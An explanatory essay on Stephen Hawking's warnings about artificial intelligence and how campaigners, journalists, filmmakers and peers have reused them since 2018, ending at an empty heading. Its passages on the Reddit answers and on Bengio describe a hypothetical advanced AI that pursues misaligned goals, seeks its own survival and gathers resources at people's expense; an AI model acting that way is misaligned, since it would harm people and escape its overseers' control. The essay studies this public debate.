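# How Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI have been reused since his death

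## What did Hawking say about AI, and in what words?

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, known among physicists for his work on black holes and to the public for *A Brief History of Time*. In the last four years of his life he spoke often about artificial intelligence. He told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a sentence that has been quoted far more widely than his other remarks on AI. Since he died in March 2018, it has appeared at the start of explainers, in films and on campaign pages, and it returned to the news during the 2023 debates over whether AI could cause human extinction.

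Hawking did no AI research. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC technology correspondent who interviewed him in 2014, later said of Hawking that AI "wasn't his particular field" (Sharpe, *Rory Cellan-Jones*, oral-history interview, 2021). But Hawking did depend on a simple form of AI. Motor neurone disease had left him unable to speak, and the subject came up because he wrote with software that guessed his next word.

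### The BBC interview, 2 December 2014

Intel had just rebuilt Hawking's communication system. Swiftkey, a British maker of smartphone keyboards, had supplied the part that learned his habits and suggested words. The BBC's news story that day, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, says Hawking gave his warning when asked about this revamp. Cellan-Jones wrote in a BBC follow-up, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, that he had asked about artificial intelligence in the context of Swiftkey's work. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a critical reply, says the question was how far engineers had come towards creating AI. Cellan-Jones asked the question, so his version is probably the most reliable. The interview also covered Hawking's robotic voice and terrorists' use of the internet.

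The BBC's written story quotes the famous sentence on its own near the top, but Hawking's answer was longer. Rappler, a Philippine news site, and *Stephen Hawking* (Tsjeng, 2014), a news item in the magazine Dazed, both include the fuller version.

| Part of the answer | Fuller version, from Rappler | Written story, from the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| AI so far | "The primitive forms of artificial intelligence we already have, have proved very useful." | A paraphrase, several paragraphs below the warning |
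| The turn | "But I think" | Nothing |
| The warning | "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" | Identical wording, as a complete sentence |
| The reason: machines | "Once humans develop artificial intelligence it would take off on its own" and then "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" | The same, without the opening clause |
| The reason: people | Humans are "limited by slow biological evolution", so they "couldn't compete and would be superseded" | The same words |

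The wording is well attested, though one report differs by a word. Ingham and Mollard (2014), in a report four days after the broadcast, also quote the opening remark about usefulness and the words "But I think". The Register's *Hawking* (2014) has "true" artificial intelligence where the other reports have "full". Both adjectives refer to a machine that can match or surpass people, as opposed to the word-prediction software on Hawking's own computer.

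In the fuller version, Hawking gave the warning as an opinion ("I think") about a possibility ("could"), with no date or probability. He argued that a machine able to improve its own design would become a better designer, and so would make the next improvement sooner. Human abilities change only over many generations, so people would fall behind and stay behind. The BBC answer doesn't explain why being overtaken would mean the end of the human race, since a machine could outstrip people at everything and still leave them alone. Hawking took up that question the following year.

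### The 2014 article

Hawking had already co-written a longer and more careful statement that spring, an article with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was timed to the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp's character becomes a superhuman machine intelligence. The Huffington Post ran it first, as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and blogs were reposting it by 22 April. The Independent published it on 1 May under a headline that began with Hawking's name. Only Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook, worked in AI. The other three were physicists.

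In the 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors worried about the near-term prospect of weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, they expected AI to bring the economy "both great wealth and great dislocation". Further ahead, they saw no physical law to stop people from building something that computes better than a brain. They also described machines repeatedly improving their own design, an idea they took from the mathematician Irving Good, who had set it out in 1965. Hawking described the same mechanism to the BBC seven months later. The article was sharper about control than his BBC answer, saying that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can.

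Hawking and his co-authors also expected AI to do a great deal of good. An end to war, disease and poverty stood "high on anyone's list", they wrote, and success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history". In the next sentence, they warned that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They asked for research. If an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would not simply leave the lights on and wait, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was preparing for AI. One of the institutes they named was the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose advisers included Hawking, Russell and Tegmark.

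### The 2015 letters and the Reddit answers

The call for research became an open letter, made public on 12 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded and that had Hawking on its scientific advisory board, drafted the letter and first circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at first, many of them AI researchers. The letter is four paragraphs long and contains no forecast of extinction. Its central request, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), is for more work on making capable systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A twelve-page companion document lists research problems, including loss of control over very advanced systems.

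In July Hawking signed a second letter, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and 1,000 AI and robotics researchers also signed it, according to *Science AMA Series*, an archived copy of a Reddit discussion (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023).

Hawking gave his fullest explanation of his own view in a Reddit discussion. Users posted questions on 27 July 2015, and his answers appeared on 8 October. He chose words on a screen at about 15 a minute, and the replies took him weeks of free time, according to UPI (2015). One questioner, who taught AI, was tired of what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", in which students who had read about Hawking and Musk expected evil machines. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people had said, and wrote, "The real risk with AI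 isn't malice but competence."

He explained this with ants. Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but will still flood an anthill in the valley. A superintelligent AI, meaning one much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, would be very good at reaching its goals, and "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble". In another answer he borrowed a point from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Whatever an advanced AI is for, it will probably try to survive and gather resources, because both help with almost any task, and it may take those resources from people. These answers add a reason missing from the BBC answer, which is that AI's speed would make people the weaker party, but the danger would come from a difference in goals.

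Some of his other answers were more measured than his warning to the BBC. When one user asked whether he was talking about current systems or preparing for a distant future, he said the latter. He wrote that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that readers should distrust anyone who was sure. Asked about jobs, he said that machines could give everyone a life of luxurious leisure if people shared the wealth the machines produced, but that the trend so far was towards "ever-increasing inequality".

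### Cambridge, 2016, and Lisbon, 2017

On 19 October 2016 Hawking spoke at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes a transcript. He told the audience that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to ...", and added, "We do not yet know which." This is the standard form of the best-or-worst line, but earlier versions appear in the 2014 article he signed with three others and in his Reddit answers.

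The speech is short, and about half of it is hopeful. Hawking saw "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can, and concluded that computers could in theory exceed human intelligence. He hoped AI would help end disease and poverty and repair some of the harm industrialisation had done to nature. He also warned of autonomous weapons, economic disruption, new means for a few people to oppress the many, and an AI with a will of its own that conflicted with ours. The BBC's report on the evening, *Stephen Hawking - will AI kill or save humankind?*, nonetheless opens with his line from two years before.

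Hawking's tone in 2017 varied with the occasion. In March he told The Times that inherited aggression combined with modern technology might destroy humanity through nuclear or biological war. *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'* (Abramson, 2017) reports that he mused about a world government that could also deal with threats such as AI. Around the start of November he gave Wired one of his bleakest statements. He expected AI to become a new form of life that outperforms humans and could replace them altogether, according to the summary in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2017).

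Days later, on 6 November, he addressed the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Hawking said AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilisation" unless people learned to prepare for the risks and avoid them. He also said "I am an optimist", and that AI could work in harmony with people if they identified the dangers early and managed its development well. Detrick (2017) reported both the warning and the optimism in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, and Lucy Ingham quoted the speech at length in *The Rise of Powerful AI*.

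Some of the wording in Hawking's Lisbon speech was not originally his. The BBC's written story of December 2014 had balanced his comments with those of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would leave us "infinitely helped", "sidelined" or "conceivably destroyed". Hawking's speech uses all three phrases in the same order, without naming Carpenter. It also includes a remark about clever machines that would "swiftly destroy millions of jobs", which is very close to one by the BBC's reporter. Whoever drafted the speech apparently worked from the BBC page. Hawking presumably agreed with the words he delivered, but they are weak evidence of how he would have put it himself.

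### *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, October 2018

Hawking was working on a book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), when he died. His colleagues, family and estate completed it from his personal archive of essays, lectures and speeches, and Hachette UK's page for the book lists its publication date as 16 October 2018. It was the first large reuse of his lines on AI. Much of its AI chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, consists of passages he had already published or spoken, joined together without dates.

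| Passage in the chapter | Where it had appeared before |
|---|---|
| Dismissing intelligent machines as a grave mistake; Irving Good; the alien message | The 2014 article |
| Useful primitive AI; runaway redesign; slow biological evolution | The BBC interview and written story, December 2014 |
| Competence and malice; the anthill; machines as far above us as we are above snails | The Reddit answers, October 2015 |
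| History as "the history of stupidity"; repairing the damage of industrialisation | The Cambridge speech, October 2016 |
| Everyone's role in science education; the "brave new world" | The Web Summit speech, November 2017 |

The editors seem to have used the Huffington Post text of the 2014 article. The aliens send a "text message" in the chapter and in the extract that Wei copied in *We should take Skynet seriously* in April 2014, but only a message in The Independent.

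The chapter repeats almost all of Hawking's BBC answer but replaces the famous clause with "I fear the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans". The BBC reporter had used those words in 2014, with "he fears" for "I fear", to paraphrase Hawking. The reporter may have been summarising something Hawking said, but the same paragraph of the chapter also contains Carpenter's hopeful view, barely altered and credited to "others", which makes the BBC page the likelier source. When the book came out, KHOU, a Texas television station, quoted the sentence as Hawking's own writing. The chapter's remark about AI researchers taking ethical issues seriously also matches one that Francesca Rossi, another signatory of the January 2015 letter, had made to New Scientist.

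The chapter reverses the sense of one passage by replacing the 2014 article's wealth and dislocation with AI automating jobs to bring "both great prosperity and equality". This fits poorly with what Hawking had written on Reddit about inequality, and the chapter doesn't explain the change. The mood also differs from Lisbon. After presenting the view that humans will stay in charge of the technology, Hawking calls himself an optimist about the human race but adds, "I am not so sure."

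Reviewers noticed signs that the book had been pieced together. In *The hawking of Stephen*, a review for the New Statesman, Brooks (2018) admired the physics but found the observations on AI "curiously prosaic" and thought it unclear where Hawking's words stopped and those of his colleagues, family and estate began. The physicist Jon Butterworth, in a Guardian review excerpted by Book Marks, repeatedly found the same explanations and phrases and was not sure that any of the people who completed the book had an overall view of it. The parallels with the BBC story support both reviewers. The chapter is a fair guide to the themes of Hawking's last years, but the dated originals are a better source for his exact words.

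Readers of the book could not tell which passages had originally been co-written. Two days after publication, Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking feared intelligent machines could destroy humans* (2018) credited Hawking alone with a phrase about weapons "we cannot even understand", which he and three co-authors had published in 2014. The publisher later sold the chapter separately as a £5.99 paperback, Hawking (2022), *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, three months before ChatGPT's release.

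## Where have the lines been used since 2018, and for what purpose?

Filmmakers used Hawking's name before his last book was published, and journalists, campaigners and politicians followed. Some wanted a striking first line, while others wanted to draw on his authority or to show that people were worried about AI long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The same quotation can serve all three purposes, but the context usually shows which was the main one.

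### Films

The documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* came out in April 2018, weeks after Hawking died, and closes with a card that reads "In Memory of STEPHEN HAWKING". The film's dialogue list, which covers on-screen text as well as speech, contains no other mention of him. The film opens with an epigraph from Mary Shelley, and living interviewees give the warnings. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had written the 2014 article with Hawking.

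The film still includes some of Hawking's themes. Elon Musk says on camera that AI wouldn't need to be evil to destroy humanity, just as people don't need to hate ants to build a road over an anthill. Hawking had made the same comparison on Reddit in 2015, with a dam instead of a road. Musk credits no one and may have got it from somewhere else. Another scene covers the July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. Hawking signed it, but the newsreader mentions only "some of the biggest names in science".

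The card is a tribute to Hawking, and it also gives the film some of his standing. It comes directly after a card with the complaint that AI is a multi-billion dollar industry "with almost no regulations". A viewer could easily conclude that Hawking had made the same complaint, though the film includes no words of his to support that.

AnyMovies' synopsis of *More Human Than Human*, another documentary from 2018, opens with the best-or-worst line. A synopsis is meant to get people to watch, so the quotation is mainly there to attract attention. It also suits the film better than the BBC line would, because the directors, Tommy Pallotta and Femke Wolting, looked for both constructive and destructive effects of AI on daily life, and Hawking's sentence allows for both. The synopsis nonetheless introduces the line as something he "warned" about and leaves out his next remark, that nobody yet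 knew which it would be.

### An explainer and its second life

On 21 December 2018 the news site Vox published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, a long introduction to the subject by the journalist Kelsey Piper. It begins with the BBC line and then Musk's description of AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat". Piper then imagines the reader's reaction ("Wait, what?") and answers that these worries are "rooted in research".

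Piper quotes Hawking because his claim was alarming enough to stop a reader and came from someone the reader had heard of. She then turns to people who study the question, writing that prominent figures at Oxford and Berkeley, and many working AI researchers, share the fear that carelessly deployed AI could permanently cut civilisation off from a good future. This is a fair use of a famous name, because the quotation opens the argument but the rest doesn't depend on it. The one weakness is the phrase "along with Hawking and Musk", which lists the two men with the researchers and might lead someone new to the field to suppose that they had done some of the research.

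Piper's article, which includes Hawking's sentence, has also been used to introduce newcomers to AI risk. In November 2020, the EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), linked to it near the start of its unit on AI risk. Readers were still trying to open the article in July 2025, more than six years after Piper wrote it, when two of them commented that Vox now required a subscription and another posted a link to an archived copy.

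### Campaign pages

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its front page displays two collective statements and then quotations from five people, in this order:

| Person | PauseAI's caption | What the quotation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Nobel Prize winner & 'Godfather of AI'" | It might be sensible to stop developing these systems |
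| Stephen Hawking | "Theoretical physicist and cosmologist" | Full AI could end the human race |
| Alan Turing | "Inventor of the modern computer" | Machines should be expected to take control |
| Stuart Russell | "Writer of the AI textbook" | The current approach ends in loss of control |
| Yoshua Bengio | "AI Turing Award winner" | A ban on powerful autonomous AI would be a good start |

Of PauseAI's five captions, only Hawking's has nothing to do with computing; it openly identifies him as a physicist. He is included partly because he is well known and partly because he, like Turing, is dead. Including both men shows that worry about AI is older than today's chatbots and that not everyone who holds it is reacting to the latest product.

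Another difference is that Hinton and Bengio, both pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, speak directly to what PauseAI wants, while Hawking's sentence is a forecast and contains no demand. Elsewhere he had asked for research, and the ban he supported was on autonomous weapons. His line can support PauseAI's view of the danger, but we can't tell from it whether he would have joined the campaign.

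ControlAI, which also campaigns against superintelligence, keeps a much longer page of quotations, sorted by the speakers' occupations. Company heads come first, and AI researchers have their own section. Hawking comes first in a later group called "Intellectuals, Philosophers & Authors", ahead of the podcaster Sam Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The label is loose, since the group also includes Scott Aaronson, a professor of computer science. But the page does separate Hawking from the people giving a professional opinion, which is more careful than most uses of his name.

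ControlAI gives Hawking a single entry, dated December 2014, which joins two pieces of his BBC answer with an ellipsis. Hinton has six, dated from May 2023 to January 2026. A living expert can keep commenting as the technology changes, so a campaign that wants to sound current will naturally quote that person more.

One entry under Russell's name, dated April 2014, comes from the article he wrote with Hawking and two others. It describes a possible future in which AI is "outsmarting financial markets" and developing weapons people cannot understand, and ends with the question of whether AI can be controlled at all. Business Insider India had credited one phrase from this passage to Hawking alone, and neither it nor the campaign group named all four authors. The news site was selling a story about Hawking and wanted his name on the words, while the campaign group had more use for Russell's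 name in a section on AI researchers.

Supporters compile similar lists for one another. One that circulates on a forum for discussing AI risk includes Hawking among four prominent scientists. It notes that the other three, Daniel Dennett, Martin Rees and Aaronson, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and for Hawking it links to the BBC.

### The news revival of 2023

That statement was one of two in 2023 that drew news coverage to the risk of human extinction from AI. The first was the pause letter in March, in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and Steve Wozniak were its best-known signatories.

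Hawking returned to the news about five weeks later, when the New York Post ran *Stephen Hawking warned AI could mean the 'end of the human race'* (2023). The fact-checking site Snopes dates the story to 1 May and confirmed that the quotation was real. RICentral's article of the same title opens with the same text and is a syndicated copy of a story headed "Flashback". The story contained nothing new from Hawking. Its news was the pause letter, and it begins "Long before Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed a letter".

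The quotation is there to show that the worry is old, and it does. But the story makes Hawking look more like a lone forerunner than he was. It doesn't mention that Musk and Wozniak signed the weapons letter with him in 2015, or that he sat on the scientific advisory board of the institute that wrote the pause letter. It also reverses the order of events by saying that Hawking's remarks "echo concerns this year" from Musk and Wozniak. To its credit, it ends with a passage from the Lisbon speech that leaves the outcome open.

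The timing also helps explain why an editor would turn to Hawking, who had died five years earlier. Hinton, who would soon become the most familiar voice on the subject, was only starting to speak out. His earliest warnings on ControlAI's page date from that same month, and in one he says he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

The story passed from the news sites into reports about social media. Anbuselvan wrote in *'End of the human race'*, a piece for the gaming and entertainment site Spiel Times, that Hawking's comments had "resurfaced online", but didn't identify a single post. The article covers much the same points as the "Flashback" story, in a similar order, from Hawking's use of simple AI to Musk's plans for a rival chatbot. It is better evidence that one news story was producing others than that people were sharing the quotation, though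 they may well have been.

Gizmodo's item on Hawking, from the same wave of interest in chatbots, is more open about why it quotes him. The writer concedes that Hawking has "admittedly been dead for several years", offers the BBC line as a relevant quotation "to throw into the mix", and reasons that he was "a pretty smart guy" whose warnings people should perhaps heed. Though written as a joke, the item spells out an appeal to authority, an argument that rests on who holds a belief. Most of the other uses make the same argument implicitly.

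Later articles revived Hawking's warnings with even less of an occasion. In August 2024, LADbible's *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died* presented the BBC line, by then almost ten years old, as that warning. It cited people's use of ChatGPT to pass law exams as a sign that he was right. In October 2025, the site's Joe Harker called another of his warnings "remarkably prescient" in light of some new AI videos. Convincing videos and good exam results show that AI has improved, but that is a much weaker claim than Hawking's, and many people who don't share his fear would accept it.

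The second public statement of 2023 did not cite Hawking. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) first names Hinton, Bengio and two company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Further down it lists the people who wrote the standard textbooks, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and the scientists behind well-known AI systems.

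Hawking is absent mainly because he was dead and could not sign. The organisers could still have quoted him, as they did another dead physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer suited their purpose better because they wanted to compare AI with nuclear weapons. They also wanted to present the warning as coming from people who had built the thing they feared, and Hawking had not built any AI.

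### Parliament and the courts

By 2023, British politicians discussing AI could cite living experts as well as Hawking. In a House of Lords debate on advanced AI and its risks on 24 July that year, at least three peers cited Hinton, according to Hansard (2023), the official record: Lord Fairfax, Lord Giddens and Viscount Chandos. Giddens did so partly to disagree with him. Lord Rees, an astrophysicist and for many years Hawking's colleague in Cambridge, didn't quote Hawking, though he was as well placed as anyone to do so. Rees was less concerned about a takeover by superintelligence than about society's dependence on networks that might fail.

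Two shorter Lords debates in January 2026 dealt directly with superintelligence, but no speaker in either mentioned Hawking. Two peers mentioned Hinton in the first debate, on 8 January (Hansard, 2026). Three peers mentioned Hinton a total of four times in the second, on 29 January (Hansard, 2026).

Peers were willing to quote the dead, and across the two debates they cited Dylan Thomas, W. B. Yeats, Thomas Aquinas, René Descartes and Turing. They seem to have preferred Hinton to Hawking because Hinton could tell them things that Hawking could not. Baroness Foster reported what Hinton had said about international rules on television the week before. Lord Tarassenko placed him at one end of the range of expert opinion on how soon superintelligence might arrive, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun at the other. Lord Goldsmith made the plainest case for listening to such people, saying that the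 warnings came from "the same people who built this technology". Baroness Cass applied this to the companies, saying, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried".

One comparison from the 2014 article did reach the chamber. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords on 8 January that the world had reacted to Turing's warning about machines as if sending an alien civilisation an out-of-office message. He credited the remark to Russell alone. As with Musk's anthill, an argument that Hawking had helped to make well known was used under a living person's name.

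These debates are a small sample, and the speeches were not independent of one another. The peers who opened the two January debates both thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, as did Foster, who spoke in both, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. The speakers' apparent shared preference for Hinton and the company heads may partly reflect what ControlAI sent them.

Lord Alton, chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, quoted Hawking to introduce a question at a hearing on 17 December, transcribed in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He read out the part of Hawking's 2014 BBC answer about AI redesigning itself and humans being limited by slow biological evolution, rather than the better-known sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Alton then told the two witnesses that the committee wondered what this would mean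 for the human race. Asked later to rate his concern about superintelligence from one to ten, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said eleven, while Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI and work, said five.

The name of the actor and writer Stephen Fry had a similar role in the same hearing. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, held up a book arguing against superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about it. Swayne had never heard of Yudkowsky, but Fry's recommendation on the back cover had caught his eye.

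The record therefore supports only a limited claim about a shift from Hawking to living experts. From 2023 onwards, people arguing a case before politicians or the press could cite scientists who worked on AI, and in these texts they usually did. Speakers and writers still opened with Hawking, when they had to get the attention of people who might not know who Hinton is. The debates from 2023 and 2026 can't show whether peers quoted Hawking more often before 2023.

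In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded, accusing it of abandoning its original mission to benefit humanity. In the complaint, his lawyers named Hawking among the "luminaries" who shared Musk's fear of AI. Musk's account of why he helped start OpenAI depends on that fear being sincere and reasonable. Hawking's name helps make it look reasonable, but has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke its promises.

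## Does it count as evidence that Hawking said it?

Musk's lawyers assumed, as most people who quote Hawking do, that his opinion on AI should count for something. It is often reasonable to rely on an authority. Most of us take a doctor's word about a medicine because the doctor knows the subject, has no stake in the answer, agrees with most other doctors and keeps up with new findings. It helps if the doctor also gives reasons that others can check. When Hawking gave his warning to the BBC, he had little stake in the answer, and he gave a reason. But he had little expertise in AI, AI experts disagreed about the danger, and the warning is now old.

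### Expertise

Several critics began with the fact that Hawking had never worked in AI. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos used the term "expanding experts" for prestigious people whose expertise in their own fields is undeniable but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos drew on expert studies, a branch of social science concerned with who counts as an expert and why, to build a chronology of such people's warnings in the press between 2014 and 2018, then traced their effect on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US.

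Galanos concluded that these commentators had helped establish the view of AI as an existential threat and influenced government documents, while experts were largely absent from the debate. The paper recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking. It also calls for research into the links between the commentators and into the origins of institutes that study future risks. A later talk by Galanos, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, more bluntly describes Hawking and Musk as popularising doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge".

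A chronology is good evidence of who spoke and when, but weaker evidence that officials would have written something different if Hawking had kept quiet, since they could also see AI improving. Experts were not entirely absent either, since Russell co-wrote the 2014 article and many AI researchers signed the open letter of January 2015. But The Independent named Hawking, not Russell, in its headline, which fits Galanos's complaint about whose views got attention.

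Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar criticism. In August 2017 The Irish Times quoted an early version of his essay, in which he wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who "possess no formal training in the field". Calo is more careful in the published version, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017), where he writes that these people "lack work experience in the field" and attributes the point to others ("Some say"). He also names Russell as one of a handful of AI experts who share the worry, and says he has heard established computer scientists voice versions of it at events.

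Calo had other arguments that don't depend on credentials:

- Nothing in AI research pointed towards a machine with the full intelligence of even a lower mammal.
- A superintelligence would have no reason to want power unless someone programmed it to. He cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun's remark that computers have no testosterone.
- A machine that destroyed the world in pursuit of some trivial goal would have to be primitive enough to pursue only that goal and clever enough to outwit everyone. Calo thought this combination unlikely.
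- Attention to a remote apocalypse could distract policymakers from present harms and discourage research on them.

The first argument was about the AI of 2017 and is now dated. The second doesn't address Hawking's Reddit explanation, in which the machine does harm without wanting to dominate anyone. The third challenges that explanation, but Calo gives little argument for his judgement of likelihood. On distraction, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to AI's present harms, according to a summary by the University of Zurich. This is reassuring about the public, but Calo was mainly worried about policymakers and research money.

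Calo isn't an AI researcher either, so a strict test of credentials would exclude his forecast along with Hawking's. It isn't obvious who the right experts are. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* that developers probably have an advantage, because they understand the technology and may see new work early. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* says developers may be the best choice but still not a good one, because their job is to solve particular technical problems, not to forecast the whole field's effect on the world.

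Hawking's knowledge of physics qualified him to judge one step of the argument, the 2014 article's claim that no physical law prevents machines from surpassing brains at computation. That claim implies only that such machines are possible, not when they might arrive or how they would behave.

### Independence

Critics of the 2023 warnings often said the warnings served the AI industry. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, and a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The introduction to an Obsolete interview with Yoshua Bengio describes a related complaint, that talk of extinction exaggerates what AI systems can do and distracts from the harm they already cause.

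This complaint doesn't apply to Hawking. He had no AI company to promote, and he spoke to the BBC a year before OpenAI existed. He wasn't a complete outsider, since he advised two organisations concerned with AI risks, CSER and the Future of Life Institute. But an advisory role is a much weaker interest than owning a company whose value depends on AI.

Hawking had borrowed from Good and Omohundro, and Russell was a co-author of the 2014 article. Hawking and Russell were largely making the same argument, so a campaign page that quotes both gives readers less independent support than it appears to. Hawking's agreement is some evidence for the argument, because it shows that an intelligent outsider found it convincing, but a second line of evidence would count for more.

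### Agreement among experts

Some early replies to Hawking drew on the opinions of specialists. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) begins with a survey of the world's most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected that machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person would arrive this century, but thought it very hard to say when. Their answers made what Hawking called "full" AI a respectable expectation, but didn't settle whether such machines would be dangerous.

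Two years later, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He argued mainly against Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the detailed case for concern. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". He treated anything that far away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

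Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni's survey had never asked about a threat. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", and he was plainly worried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that these would be bad on balance or extremely bad. More importantly, Dafoe and Russell wrote, Bostrom had explained why a machine cleverer than the people who set its goals might do great harm, and his case didn't depend on superintelligence being close, so a poll about dates can't refute it.

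Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk. Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case, since Etzioni's data answered a different question. But they also appealed to authority by listing "luminaries" who had pointed to the risks, including Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky.

Experts still disagreed after ChatGPT was released. In 2023 LeCun called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called them "an absurd use of our time", according to an article reposted by The Living Library. More recently, three of the five experts in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no. Anyone who quotes Hawking as if he spoke for all scientists is therefore overstating the case, but the disagreement isn't reassuring either.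 Bengio told the Financial Times in May 2023, "If we disagree it means we don't know", and concluded that people should protect themselves.

### How Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

Bengio's case is a useful test of how far to trust expert opinion, because he rejected Hawking's warning and later gave a similar one. In January 2016 he discussed Hawking's and Musk's fears in an interview with Will Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. Asked about AI that improves itself and becomes hard to control, Bengio answered, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

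He said much the same in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews by Martin Ford. AI Impacts reproduces his answer, in which he called the scenarios "not realistic" and incompatible with "how we build AI right now", though he thought it was fine for some people to study them.

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its argument about losing control of superhuman AI. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he carried on with his work. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20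 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023 and the extinction statement in May. He had been reading more about AI safety and had concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He hasn't reversed his position since. In October 2025 Fortune quoted him warning about machines much smarter than people with "their own preservation goals".

Bengio's earlier dismissals were mostly about the systems of the day. They were reasonable descriptions but poor guides to the next ten years, as he says himself. He adds that researchers want to see their work as good for the world, so they tend to find comfort in reassuring arguments. That gives an outsider like Hawking one small advantage, since his career didn't depend on AI turning out well.

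None of this shows that Hawking had special foresight. Bengio changed his mind because of language models, which Hawking hadn't predicted, and because of his own reading about control. Hawking gave no date, so his forecast couldn't be early or late. The two men's statements also didn't contradict each other, because Bengio was describing current methods and Hawking was describing what would happen once someone built full AI.

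Citing Bengio while ignoring LeCun would also be misleading, since LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but did not come to share their worries about AI. AI Impacts warns readers of its own collection to expect strong selection bias in who gets quoted and which of their statements are used.

### The reason Hawking gave

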